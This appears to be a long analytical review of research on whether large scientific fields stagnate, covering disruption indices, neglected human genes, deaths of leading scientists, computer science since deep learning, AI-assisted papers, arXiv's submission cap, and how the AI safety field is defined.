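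The correlation between citations and disruption scores is also hard to interpret because both are calculated from some of the same numbers. A paper with *i* = 6, *j* = 2 and *k* = 92 scores 0.04. A paper with ten times as many citations but the same *k* has *i* = 60 and *j* = 20, and scores 0.23. If *i* and *j* are swapped, the scores become −0.04 and −0.23. More citations therefore go with higher scores when *i* is usually larger than *j*, and with lower scores when *j* is usually larger. If longer reference lists made *j* larger than *i* for most papers, the correlation would turn from positive to negative without any change in how physicists treated disruptive work.

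Chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose each citation has a one-in-three chance of counting towards *i* and otherwise counts towards *j*. A paper with one citation then has a 33% chance of a positive score, while a paper with ten has about an 8% chance. Papers with positive scores would therefore tend to have few citations. Zeng and colleagues found that the correlation still declined among papers with at least ten citations, but this restriction only reduces the problem.

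They also tried three measures that don't use later citations to a paper: the age of its references, how popular those references are, and how unusual their combination is. Over time, papers that cited older, less popular and more diverse work came to receive fewer citations relative to others. These measures avoid the overlap between citations and disruption scores, but whether they capture originality is debatable. Zeng and colleagues treat older references as a sign of innovative work, while Park and colleagues found that papers citing older work were less disruptive.

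These extra measures support the trend over time. The comparison between large and small subfields matters most for judging the effect of size, but it used only citation counts and disruption scores. Zeng and colleagues could strengthen that comparison by comparing subfields within the same year and using the popularity and diversity of references instead of the disruption index.

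## Neglected genes and the deaths of leading scientists

Citation shares and the disruption index both depend on what authors put in their reference lists. Two lines of research in the life sciences rely on these lists much less. One counts how many papers study each human gene. The other tracks who publishes in a subfield before and after one of its leading scientists dies.

### Attention to human genes

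Humans have about 20,000 genes that encode proteins. Biologists have had a nearly complete list of them since the draft genome sequence appeared in 2001, so unlike researchers in most other fields, they can see which topics they are neglecting.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 sources of data on these genes and found that the attention a gene received depended heavily on its research history. Genes reported by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. On average, they received about five times as much attention as genes reported later. The number of papers on each gene up to 2010 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number from 2011 to 2015.

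A field's canon can change even if its topics don't. For example, researchers could study one cancer gene for forty years while replacing every leading paper about it. Citation counts can also reflect a paper's usefulness as a tool, and molecular biology's most-cited paper describes a protein test. Counts of papers per gene have a milder version of this problem. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that famous genes such as the cancer gene *TP53* may gain papers partly because researchers in many areas use them as reference markers.

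### Why some genes attract more papers

Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on a gene from 430 of the gene's physical, chemical and biological features. On genes left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual paper counts was 0.64. With only 15 features, it was 0.61. These included the gene's length, its activity in various tissues and how strongly its protein repels water. Researchers had already suspected that such features made genes easier or harder to study with older laboratory methods. For example, a protein is easier to detect if many tissues make it in large amounts.

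Adding the year of the first paper on each gene raised the correlation to 0.75. Adding the number of papers on the corresponding genes in other species, instead of the year, raised it to 0.87, but that number partly reflects the same attention it is used to predict, since work on a mouse gene often prompts work on the human one. An early start also mattered among chemically very similar genes. In families with numbered members, such as *AKT1* and *AKT2*, the first member tended to have more papers than the second.

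The model also predicted how much money each gene received from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73. However, Stoeger and colleagues estimated funding by dividing each project's money equally among its papers, and then among the genes in those papers, so a gene with more papers will usually appear to have more money. Comparing grant types is more informative. Even in papers supported by NIH grants for exploratory or innovative research, about 5% of genes accounted for half of the output, as in the wider literature.

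Career prospects may also push researchers towards familiar genes. According to Northwestern University's *Human Genes* (2018), a summary of the study, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who focused on poorly characterised genes were 50% less likely to become independent researchers. The gap mainly affected those working on the least-studied fifth of genes, and outcomes differed little between the middle fifth and the most-studied fifth. Researchers who worked on obscure genes may also have differed in other ways, such as the prestige of their laboratories.

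A lack of citations doesn't seem to explain the penalty. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, found that since the mid-2000s, papers on genes new to the literature had been about twice as likely to become highly cited as papers on older genes. Part of the difference may come from the larger teams and wider scope of the papers on new genes. Published papers may also make working on an unknown gene look safer than it is, because a student who spends three years on one and finds nothing may have no paper to count.

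Stoeger and Amaral also calculated disruption scores and found that papers that introduced a new gene scored only about 3 percentile points higher than papers on older genes, while papers on genes introduced in the previous five years scored about 15 points lower. Evidently, papers can move to a new topic without displacing earlier papers, at least as the index measures displacement.

### Where neglected genes drop out

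Modern experiments can examine nearly every gene at once, which should bring neglected genes to researchers' attention. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined four types of experiment, comparing the genes with statistically significant results, called hits, with those that authors named in titles or abstracts.

| Type of experiment | Studies | Hits | Hits named by the original authors | Hits named in papers citing the studies |
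|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| Disabling genes with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Proteins that bind to one another | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Genetic links to traits and diseases | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |

An abstract has room for only a few genes, so the low numbers alone are not surprising. Hits in the gene-activity and CRISPR experiments had been studied about as much as human genes in general, but the hits that authors named in abstracts came disproportionately from the most-studied fifth of genes. Later papers either repeated this preference or weakened it slightly. Neglected genes therefore dropped out mainly between the experiment and the write-up, although Richardson and colleagues could not identify the exact step.

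They also tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed as influences on this choice, and found that 33 were associated with it in at least one type of experiment. The strongest included the number of existing papers on a gene and the availability of a plasmid, a ready-made piece of DNA that laboratories use to study it. A plasmid's availability could be a result of attention to a gene as well as a cause, because laboratories make plasmids for genes they already study.

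Being a hit in at least one of 148 studies is weak evidence that a gene matters, because the 18,295 hits for gene activity include nearly every human gene. Authors with thousands of hits may reasonably name the few whose functions readers already understand, so omitting the rest doesn't show that they chose badly.

### Whether the neglected genes matter

Stoeger and colleagues argue that the attention genes receive is out of proportion to their importance. The most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones, but were only three to five times as likely to show certain signs of importance, such as a genetic link to a human trait. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because sorting genes by attention guarantees a wide gap in attention and usually a narrower one in anything only partly correlated with it.

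Individual cases are more convincing. The gene *C1orf106* has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before the 2018 study, when experiments showed that it helps regulate the junctions between cells. Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of the genes an NIH initiative identified as promising Alzheimer's targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

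They also built software to help researchers find neglected genes, and an early version led them to one called *Sfpq*. Their work on it suggested that long genes become less active as animals age, and they published supporting evidence from several species in December 2022. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months. This agreement makes the result more credible but also suggests that researchers could have reached it without the software.

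Technical obstacles explain less of the neglect than they once did. About 27% of genes had never had the equivalent of one full paper written about them, but Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help researchers plan experiments for 83% of these neglected genes.

But some neglect may be justified. Eswaran and colleagues compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample of those ranked below 10,000. The little-studied genes were less active, worked in fewer tissues and tended to have evolved more recently, all of which can make them harder to study. Their proteins had also changed faster since the human and macaque lineages separated. Natural selection usually removes changes to proteins that an organism depends on, so the average neglected gene is probably somewhat less essential. If so, spreading papers equally across genes would be a poor goal, but that wouldn't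 justify ignoring genes with strong links to disease.

### Attention and knowledge

A gene with many papers isn't necessarily one that biologists understand well. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured knowledge separately from attention, using a database called the Gene Ontology that describes what proteins do in standard terms. Specific terms count for more than general ones. If a proportion *p* of the proteins with a broad term also have a narrower one, learning that a protein has the narrower term adds

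log₂(1/*p*)

bits of information. A function that half of them share adds 1 bit, while one that only 1 in 1,024 have adds 10.

By this measure, knowledge about human proteins remained highly unequal from 2013 to 2022, despite several initiatives to reduce the inequality. How much was known about a protein correlated only weakly with how often papers mentioned it. One possible reason is that many papers on famous proteins reveal little new about what those proteins do. Another is that the database is missing much of what the papers report, a gap that Phan and colleagues also emphasise.

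Stoeger and colleagues connect their findings to the claim that fields ossify as their annual output grows, and they list an overwhelming choice of research options as a possible cause. Their own evidence points more directly to tools, grants and careers. They also found that inequality in papers per gene had been stable since 2000, while biomedical research kept growing. If annual output were the main cause, inequality should have risen, unless something else, such as newly identified genes, offset the effect. A proper test would compare larger and smaller research communities, which the gene studies didn't do.

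### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Tools, grants and careers all favour the same genes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A scientist's death makes causes easier to study, because it removes one person from a subfield at a time that usually has little to do with the state of the research. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences.

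"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" began with 12,935 elite researchers, selected for achievements such as citations, funding, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 of the deaths were sudden.

To define subfields, Azoulay and colleagues started with the papers each scientist had published as last author in their last five years. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, an algorithm found others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It did not use citations or collaborations, which might change after the scientist's death. The subfield built from a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, contained 72 related papers.

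This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields around papers by elite scientists who were still alive. They matched the starting papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the affected subfields relative to the change in the matched ones. If output fell from 10 papers a year to 9 in an affected subfield and from 10 to 8 in its match, the estimated effect would be a relative increase of 12.5%.

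After a scientist's death, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Grants showed the same pattern. Publications in the affected and matched subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the difference. Output in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then fell, so part of the relative increase was a slower decline.

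The additional papers by non-collaborators were often influential. Azoulay and colleagues compared each paper's citations with those of all biomedical papers from the same year. The number of papers in the top 1% rose by about 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by about 26%. The number outside the top quarter did not clearly change. Unlike the changes in who published, these results depend on citations.

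Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer research and were more likely to draw only on work from outside the subfield. Their papers did not score as especially disruptive. They brought in new ideas without necessarily displacing the old ones, so even this growth might not have changed the canon.

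### Which subfields stayed closed

Leading scientists rarely controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a prominent figure. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of scientists with above-median citations and by about 4% after the others' deaths.

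The former co-authors could still make entry difficult. The table covers only the subfields of the more eminent scientists and splits them at the median of each characteristic.

| Characteristic of the subfield or former co-authors | Change in papers by non-collaborators, below median | Change, above median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
| Share of references to work within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
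| Tendency to collaborate in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by former co-authors | +16% | +9% |
| Former co-authors on NIH funding panels | +14% | −8% |
| Former co-authors' share of NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

In all six comparisons, outsiders entered less where the barriers were higher. The individual comparisons are uncertain, and the 8% fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subfields could also have differed in other ways. Even so, the result for funding panels gives some support to Bretscher's proposal for a second panel of non-specialists.

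It is less clear that science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in these subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working paper that leading scientists tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long", but in the published version they declined to draw concrete policy conclusions. They noted that control by a leading scientist might help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of such control might encourage people to take risks earlier in their careers. They also cautioned against applying the results to fields that work very differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

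The deaths are nevertheless good evidence that people can keep a subfield closed to newcomers for reasons other than the number of papers. The average subfield had only about 76 papers when the scientist died, few enough for a newcomer to read, so reader overload within the subfield probably doesn't explain why it was closed. Total output also hardly changed after the death, but the people writing the papers and the sources they cited did.

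Field size could still matter indirectly. These subfields all belonged to the enormous biomedical literature, and a larger field might give its leading scientists more prestige or more allies on funding panels. Azoulay and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could check whether a leading scientist's death has a larger effect on subfields within larger fields.

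## Computer science since 2012 and the rise of AI-assisted papers

In the life sciences, outsiders often entered a subfield only after its leading scientist had died. Artificial intelligence changed direction much faster. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, grew out of an approach that most AI researchers had abandoned for decades. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Within a few years neural networks dominated the field.

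Computer science since 2012 is a hard case for Chu and Evans. Their ten largest subjects include two branches of computer science, and their theory predicts that new ideas rarely displace the canon in fields that large. One exception can't refute a claim about what is rare, but Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the Transformer (a 2017 network design for processing language) and large language models, which generate text. The later two built on neural networks, so they could also count as extensions of a single upheaval.

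The speed of the change fits the theory better. One of the 2021 study's six predictions was that successful papers in large fields rise at once instead of gradually. Lu and colleagues found that the original AlexNet and Transformer papers' shares of citations each peaked sharply and then declined. Neural networks themselves had been neglected for decades, which is consistent with the claim that crowded fields overlook good ideas, although they also needed more data and computing power than earlier researchers had.

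The ImageNet competition may help explain why reader overload did not protect the older methods. Anyone can compare error rates on a public test, so overloaded readers don't have to rely on fame. If this explanation is right, established methods should be easier to overturn in fields with agreed tests than in equally large fields without them.

The 2021 data are poorly suited to checking this because they end in 2014 and come from Web of Science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports that Web of Science covers conference papers less fully than OpenAlex does. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

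### A narrower field after 2017

Lu and colleagues asked whether each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one could come. They picked ten keywords from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, favouring words that were frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They counted how many papers shared each keyword. The Gini coefficient of these counts stayed at about 0.26 until 2017 and rose to 0.33 by 2025.

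Computer science grew enormously between 1990 and 2017, yet its keywords did not become more concentrated, even after AlexNet. This is evidence against field size as the cause of concentration. Lu and colleagues therefore attribute it to researchers converging on one successful approach rather than to the number of papers.

Growth in the number of papers could still explain part of the later rise. A coefficient of 0.26 is low for word counts, since a few words are usually far more common than the rest. Many of the keywords were probably rare words that appeared in about the same small number of papers. As a field publishes more, the counts for such words can spread out, as citation counts did in electrical engineering. Steady growth wouldn't cause a sudden break, but a burst of growth might contribute to one.

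A change in the mix of research could also raise the coefficient. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, while the shares of computer systems and theory shrank. If AI and the rest of computer science each have 100 keywords of their own, use each of them equally often and publish half the papers, the coefficient is 0. If AI's share then rises to 70%, the coefficient rises to 0.2, although neither group has become narrower. The "AI" category is also broad, since it includes fuzzy logic, handwriting recognition and applications of QR codes.

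Citations also became more unequal, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. OpenAlex's yearly citation counts are incomplete before 2012, so there are only about five years of reliable data before the break. Lu and colleagues also counted backward and left out uncited papers, the method most likely to show rising inequality. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reference lists in computer science preprints grew by about two references a year until 2022. Without a correction for the growing number of citations, it is unclear how much of the rise in inequality reflects a change in what authors chose to cite.

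### Researchers and reviewers

Lu and colleagues labelled 3.7 million authors each year by the area in which they published most: AI, systems or theory. Of the 918,862 changes of label, 53.8% were moves into AI, and the other 46.2% were moves out of AI or between systems and theory. Moves into AI therefore outnumbered moves out by at least about 70,000, or about 2% of the authors. The difference could be much larger, but many of the moves may be slight, because an author who publishes one paper a year changes label whenever a single paper falls into a different category.

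In a regression on these moves, the probability of moving into AI peaked 31.8 years after an author's first publication. Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career, but their supplement defines age as years since first publication, not years since birth. The probability also peaked among authors at the 82nd percentile for past publications. When they measured status by citations instead, their coefficients imply that the probability kept rising up to the most-cited authors.

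If these estimates are right, many established computer scientists joined the new approach instead of defending an old one, which may help explain how a minority approach took over so quickly. However, the regression covers every move since 1990, including those made long before AlexNet.

Lu and colleagues also examined 73,089 peer reviews of papers submitted to 45 conferences and workshops. Between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' reported confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. This is closer to direct evidence of overload than any citation count, because it comes from people judging new papers. Lu and colleagues suggest that confidence fell because many newcomers have become reviewers and many papers now use AI methods outside their reviewers' expertise.

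The size of the fall is uncertain because the venues changed. Almost all the early reviews came from one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), while most other venues enter the data in 2023 or later. Lu and colleagues also rescaled each venue's scores to run from 0 to 5. A confidence score of 4 becomes 3.75 at a venue where reviewers used scores from 1 to 5, but 3.33 where they used only 2 to 5. Adding venues where no reviewer gave a 1 would therefore lower the average even if no reviewer felt less confident.

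### Ideas counted as nouns

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust ideas depends on a different measure, which treats each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun qualifies in a year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as new the first time it qualifies and as dead after three years in a row without qualifying, though it can later revive. The active stock is every noun that has ever qualified and is not currently dead.

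By this count, the share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. After each breakthrough, the active stock grew along an S-shaped curve and then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The stock has begun to bend downwards again since large language models arrived. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs take up more of researchers' attention and leave less variety for later breakthroughs.

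Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. Computer scientists already used the words "transformer" and "attention" before 2017, so the count would probably have missed the most important idea of that year. It would include the name of a minor dataset if enough papers mentioned it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases. These can distinguish a new use of an old word, but the number of phrases also grows when authors describe the same thing differently.

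The threshold of ten papers is also a problem because it stays fixed as the field grows. A noun qualifies if one paper in 10,000 uses it in a year with 100,000 papers, but one in 50,000 is enough in a year with 500,000. The count of "ideas" can therefore rise when the field grows faster, and fall when growth slows or records are incomplete, regardless of any change in the ideas themselves.

The fitted curves add little evidence. The S-shaped part is

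L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where *n*₀ is the starting level, *K* the amount of growth before the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the year of fastest growth. After a saturation year *t*_d, Lu and colleagues multiply this curve by

e^(−r_d(t − t_d)),

which makes it decline at the rate *r*_d. That gives six adjustable numbers for each cycle, but the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has at most six annual counts. A curve this flexible can come close to almost any six points. The formula also allows the stock to depart from the S-curve only by falling below it.

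The figures for the most recent years are the least reliable. The data come from a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, and a noun can't qualify in 2025 without papers from 2026. The 2024 figures depend on papers from 2025, which the database had not finished recording. If the series runs to 2025, any noun that failed to qualify in 2023 and 2024 automatically counts as dead. This could exaggerate both the severe drop after the Transformer and the latest downturn. Lu and colleagues did not fit a separate curve to the period since 2022, which they concede is too short for a definitive claim.

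They also repeated the analysis for structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The number of new nouns peaked as cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules at very low temperatures, became widely used. It peaked again, at a lower level, after the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. This suggests that a burst of new vocabulary followed by a decline also occurs outside computer science. The results give weaker support to the claim that each breakthrough exhausts ideas faster, because the stock of active nouns grew again after AlphaFold, apparently as researchers returned to old problems that it had made solvable. The number of new nouns has also been rising again since 2024, and nobody has established why.

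### Topic diversity in full texts

Bekkerman and colleagues instead used the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They drew 100,000 random pairs of papers for each discipline and year and measured how much the scientific terms in each pair overlapped.

Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, runs from 0 for two papers with an identical mix of terms to 1 for two papers with no terms in common. If both papers use the same number of terms, all equally often, and share a fraction *s* of them, the distance is √(1 − *s*). Such papers are about 0.71 apart if they share half their terms and about 0.95 apart if they share a tenth.

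In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade, almost in a straight line. This fall is more significant than it looks because most pairs of papers have almost nothing in common. In the simple case, a fall from 0.980 to 0.964 would mean that the overlap had grown from about 4% to 7%. The distance barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in the health and life sciences too, but most of that decline disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases from licences, ethics statements and similar text.

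They did not apply a similar filter to computer science, where reference lists may explain part of the decline. The names of two leading AI conferences rose in the ranking of most common terms, "neural information processing systems" from 107th to 15th and "International Conference on Machine Learning" from 257th to 56th. Longer papers are a less likely explanation, because physics papers lengthened faster than computer science papers until 2022 while their topics stayed as diverse.

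Both studies found that computer science narrowed before language models became widely available, but they differ on when this began. Lu and colleagues found no change until 2017, while Bekkerman and colleagues found a steady decline from 2015 and no sign of a break in 2017. Their test for a 2017 break was weak because it had only two years of earlier change to compare with the years after. They also used preprints, which may have shifted towards deep learning sooner than the journals and conferences in OpenAlex.

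Their results don't fit well with a theory based on field size. Their sample had more physics papers than computer science papers (530,000 to 440,000), yet only computer science narrowed. Growth doesn't explain the results well either, because computer science narrowed more slowly when it grew faster. By the sum of their regional estimates, its annual output rose by about 4,300 papers a year until 2022 and by about 13,100 a year afterwards. The average distance between its papers fell by 0.0019 a year in the first period and by 0.0011 a year in the second.

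Narrower topics also do not imply a fixed canon. Computer science converged on a small set of subjects while replacing much of what it wrote about. "Large language models" was not among the field's thousand most common terms in 2015 but ranked 21st by 2025, and "deep learning" climbed from 152nd to 31st. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Bekkerman and colleagues calculated how much the ranking of the fifty most-cited computer science papers changes from year to year, which would be the most direct measure of ossification.

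### Scientists who use AI methods

AI may also change how other sciences grow. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to separate the use of AI from its development. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from older statistical techniques to deep learning, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The study does not cover researchers who only used AI to help them write.

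Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. These ratios probably exaggerate AI's effect on output and citations, because the study counted scientists as AI users if they had ever published a paper that used it, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If each paper independently had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with thirty about a 20% chance. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

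Their best-known result is that AI use "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers with similar content are close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. This difference between two kinds of paper doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. AI papers would narrow science only if they replaced work on more distant topics, and they could not have replaced much when they were 0.75% of the literature.

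Some of the difference may also come from shared methods. Two papers that both describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. But Hao and colleagues found the same narrowing in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful. Similarly, researchers studying human genes have favoured the ones their tools made easy to study.

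Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 versus 0.690 for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work. A famous paper in such a field could keep its place because its followers don't combine their results into something that would replace it.

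Ding and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from over a million papers published between 2004 and 2024. They scored each paper on a combination of novelty and citations, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth. Because the score includes citations, this result partly repeats the finding that AI papers are cited more. The two studies are compatible, since each AI paper can combine existing knowledge in an unusual way while AI papers as a group stay close together. Ding and colleagues also found that researchers who applied existing AI tools did better on new combinations than on new concepts, which they measured by new phrases.

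### More papers, and a limit on submissions

Since late 2022, researchers have also been able to use language models to write papers on any subject. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that using language models raised output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. Many of the largest gains went to authors whose first language was not English.

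This kind of growth could separate the two mechanisms that Chu and Evans proposed, reader overload and crowding among new ideas. If language models help researchers write up the same ideas in more papers, overload should get worse but crowding should not. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing used to accompany better work but now tends to accompany weaker work. Readers who can no longer use polished prose as a sign of quality may rely more on an author's reputation or citations, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

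So far the effect on content seems small. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words, including "underscore" and "establish", became significantly more frequent after 2022, and that the change was greatest in computer science. Topics did not converge any faster in computer science, physics or mathematics. The study had only three years of data after the change, which is too little to rule out a slow effect.

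The volume of papers has changed much more. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

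On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. In her statement, Boboris explained that moderators used to restrain only the few people who far exceeded the practical limit on how quickly anyone could write papers. That limit may no longer hold with AI. She called the new rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

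The arXiv rule is much milder than the limits on publication that Chu and Evans had considered impractical, because it still lets a person post 24 papers a year and doesn't restrict journals or conferences. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the submitter, not to every author, and expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data can't show whether the total would have been higher without the rule.

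Avasthi (2026) objected that the rule makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors have more to lose by submitting risky work. This resembles Chu and Evans' worry that authors with a fixed allowance would use it on safe work.

Avasthi also noted that submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to the whole server had doubled. This uneven growth allows a better test of the effect of field size than most of the data from 1960 to 2014, when fields usually grew over time. Researchers could compare changes in the canon across arXiv categories that grew at very different rates in the same two years. By Chu and Evans' within-subject estimate, a sixfold increase should raise the correlation between successive rankings by about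 0.07 and a doubling by about 0.03. Effects this small would be hard to detect in one category but might be detectable across arXiv's many categories.

### When prolific authors do more of the reviewing

Several conferences, including ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning, have also responded to the surge in papers by requiring authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues argue that this could narrow what a field accepts. The policy arrived at about the same time as large language models, so they could not isolate its effect in real data and built a simulation instead.

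The simulation has 100 scientists. Five are prolific and submit an average of 20 papers a round, while the other 95 submit an average of two. Each paper has a position on a two-dimensional map of topics, near its author's interests. The five prolific scientists start close together in the middle of the map, and the others are spread widely around them. Three reviewers score each paper, and the top quarter are accepted.

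A scientist's chance of being chosen as a reviewer depends partly on how close the paper is to their tastes, and partly on a weight of

w = 1 + ρk,

where *k* is the number of papers they submitted that round and ρ is the strength of the policy. Without the policy, ρ is 0 and everyone has the same weight. At the middle setting, ρ is 3, so a typical prolific scientist has a weight of 61 and a typical regular one has a weight of 7.

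Ignoring the matching by topic, the five prolific scientists would write 5% of the reviews without the policy, about 31% at the middle setting, and about 34% at the strongest setting, where ρ is 15. The last figure is close to their share of submissions. Most of the change in who reviews therefore happens by the middle setting.

Reviewers in the simulation lower a paper's score by 1.5 times the square of its distance from their own tastes. They subtract a further 0.2 times the square of its distance from its author's expertise, to represent lower quality. As prolific scientists do more of the reviewing, papers near the middle of the map gain an advantage. Authors then shift their interests towards their accepted papers, and their tastes as reviewers shift too. Over 120 rounds, accepted papers clustered more tightly around the prolific group's tastes when the policy was stronger.

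The result depends heavily on the assumptions that taste counts 7.5 times as much as quality and that the prolific scientists all begin with similar interests. If their interests were scattered across the map, giving them more reviews would not favour any one region. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and present the model as an illustration of what could happen, not as a prediction. The policy is also meant to make people who submit more papers do more of the reviewing, which the model doesn't reward. With 290 papers a round and three reviews for each, equal sharing would give everyone about nine reviews, whether they had submitted two papers or twenty.

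Real reviews offer some evidence on whether reviewers' tastes keep out papers that change a field. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) examined 36,113 submissions to ICLR, which also publishes AI safety research. Submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Huang used a newer measure of disruption that represents each paper by two lists of numbers, one based on the earlier work its citations lead back to and the other on the later work whose citations lead back to it. A paper scores high when the two lists differ greatly.

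Reviewers' scores had almost no relation to this measure, with a correlation of no more than 0.005 in either direction. Accepted and rejected papers also averaged nearly the same on it, whereas rejected papers should have averaged higher if reviewers systematically rejected disruptive work. However, Huang could not match 23% of the submissions to a citation database. Most of those were rejected papers that had never been posted elsewhere, and they would include any disruptive ideas that rejection had suppressed.

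Huang describes average disruption at ICLR as essentially flat while submissions grew 24-fold, which would be evidence against an effect of field size. A modest decline is still possible, because the average was highest in 2017 (0.823) and lowest in 2024 (0.747), a difference of about two thirds of the typical spread among papers in a single year. The measure also counts only citations between ICLR papers, and the newest papers have had little time to be cited.

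## How large the AI safety literature is, and what its size predicts

AI safety research is a small but fast-growing part of the recent surge in computer science papers. Applying the 2021 study to AI safety requires knowing how many papers the field produces each year. Recent estimates range from a few hundred to about 10,000, mostly because people disagree about what counts as AI safety.

### What counts as AI safety

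AI safety research includes alignment (making a system act as people intend), interpretability (working out how a model's internal computations produce its output), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini write in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that there is no consensus on what else belongs in the field. They favour including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would cover work on discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. They find that many safety researchers instead reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering.

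Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's borders influence what its researchers have to read and whom they work with. This matters here because Chu and Evans' overload argument is about how much researchers have to read.

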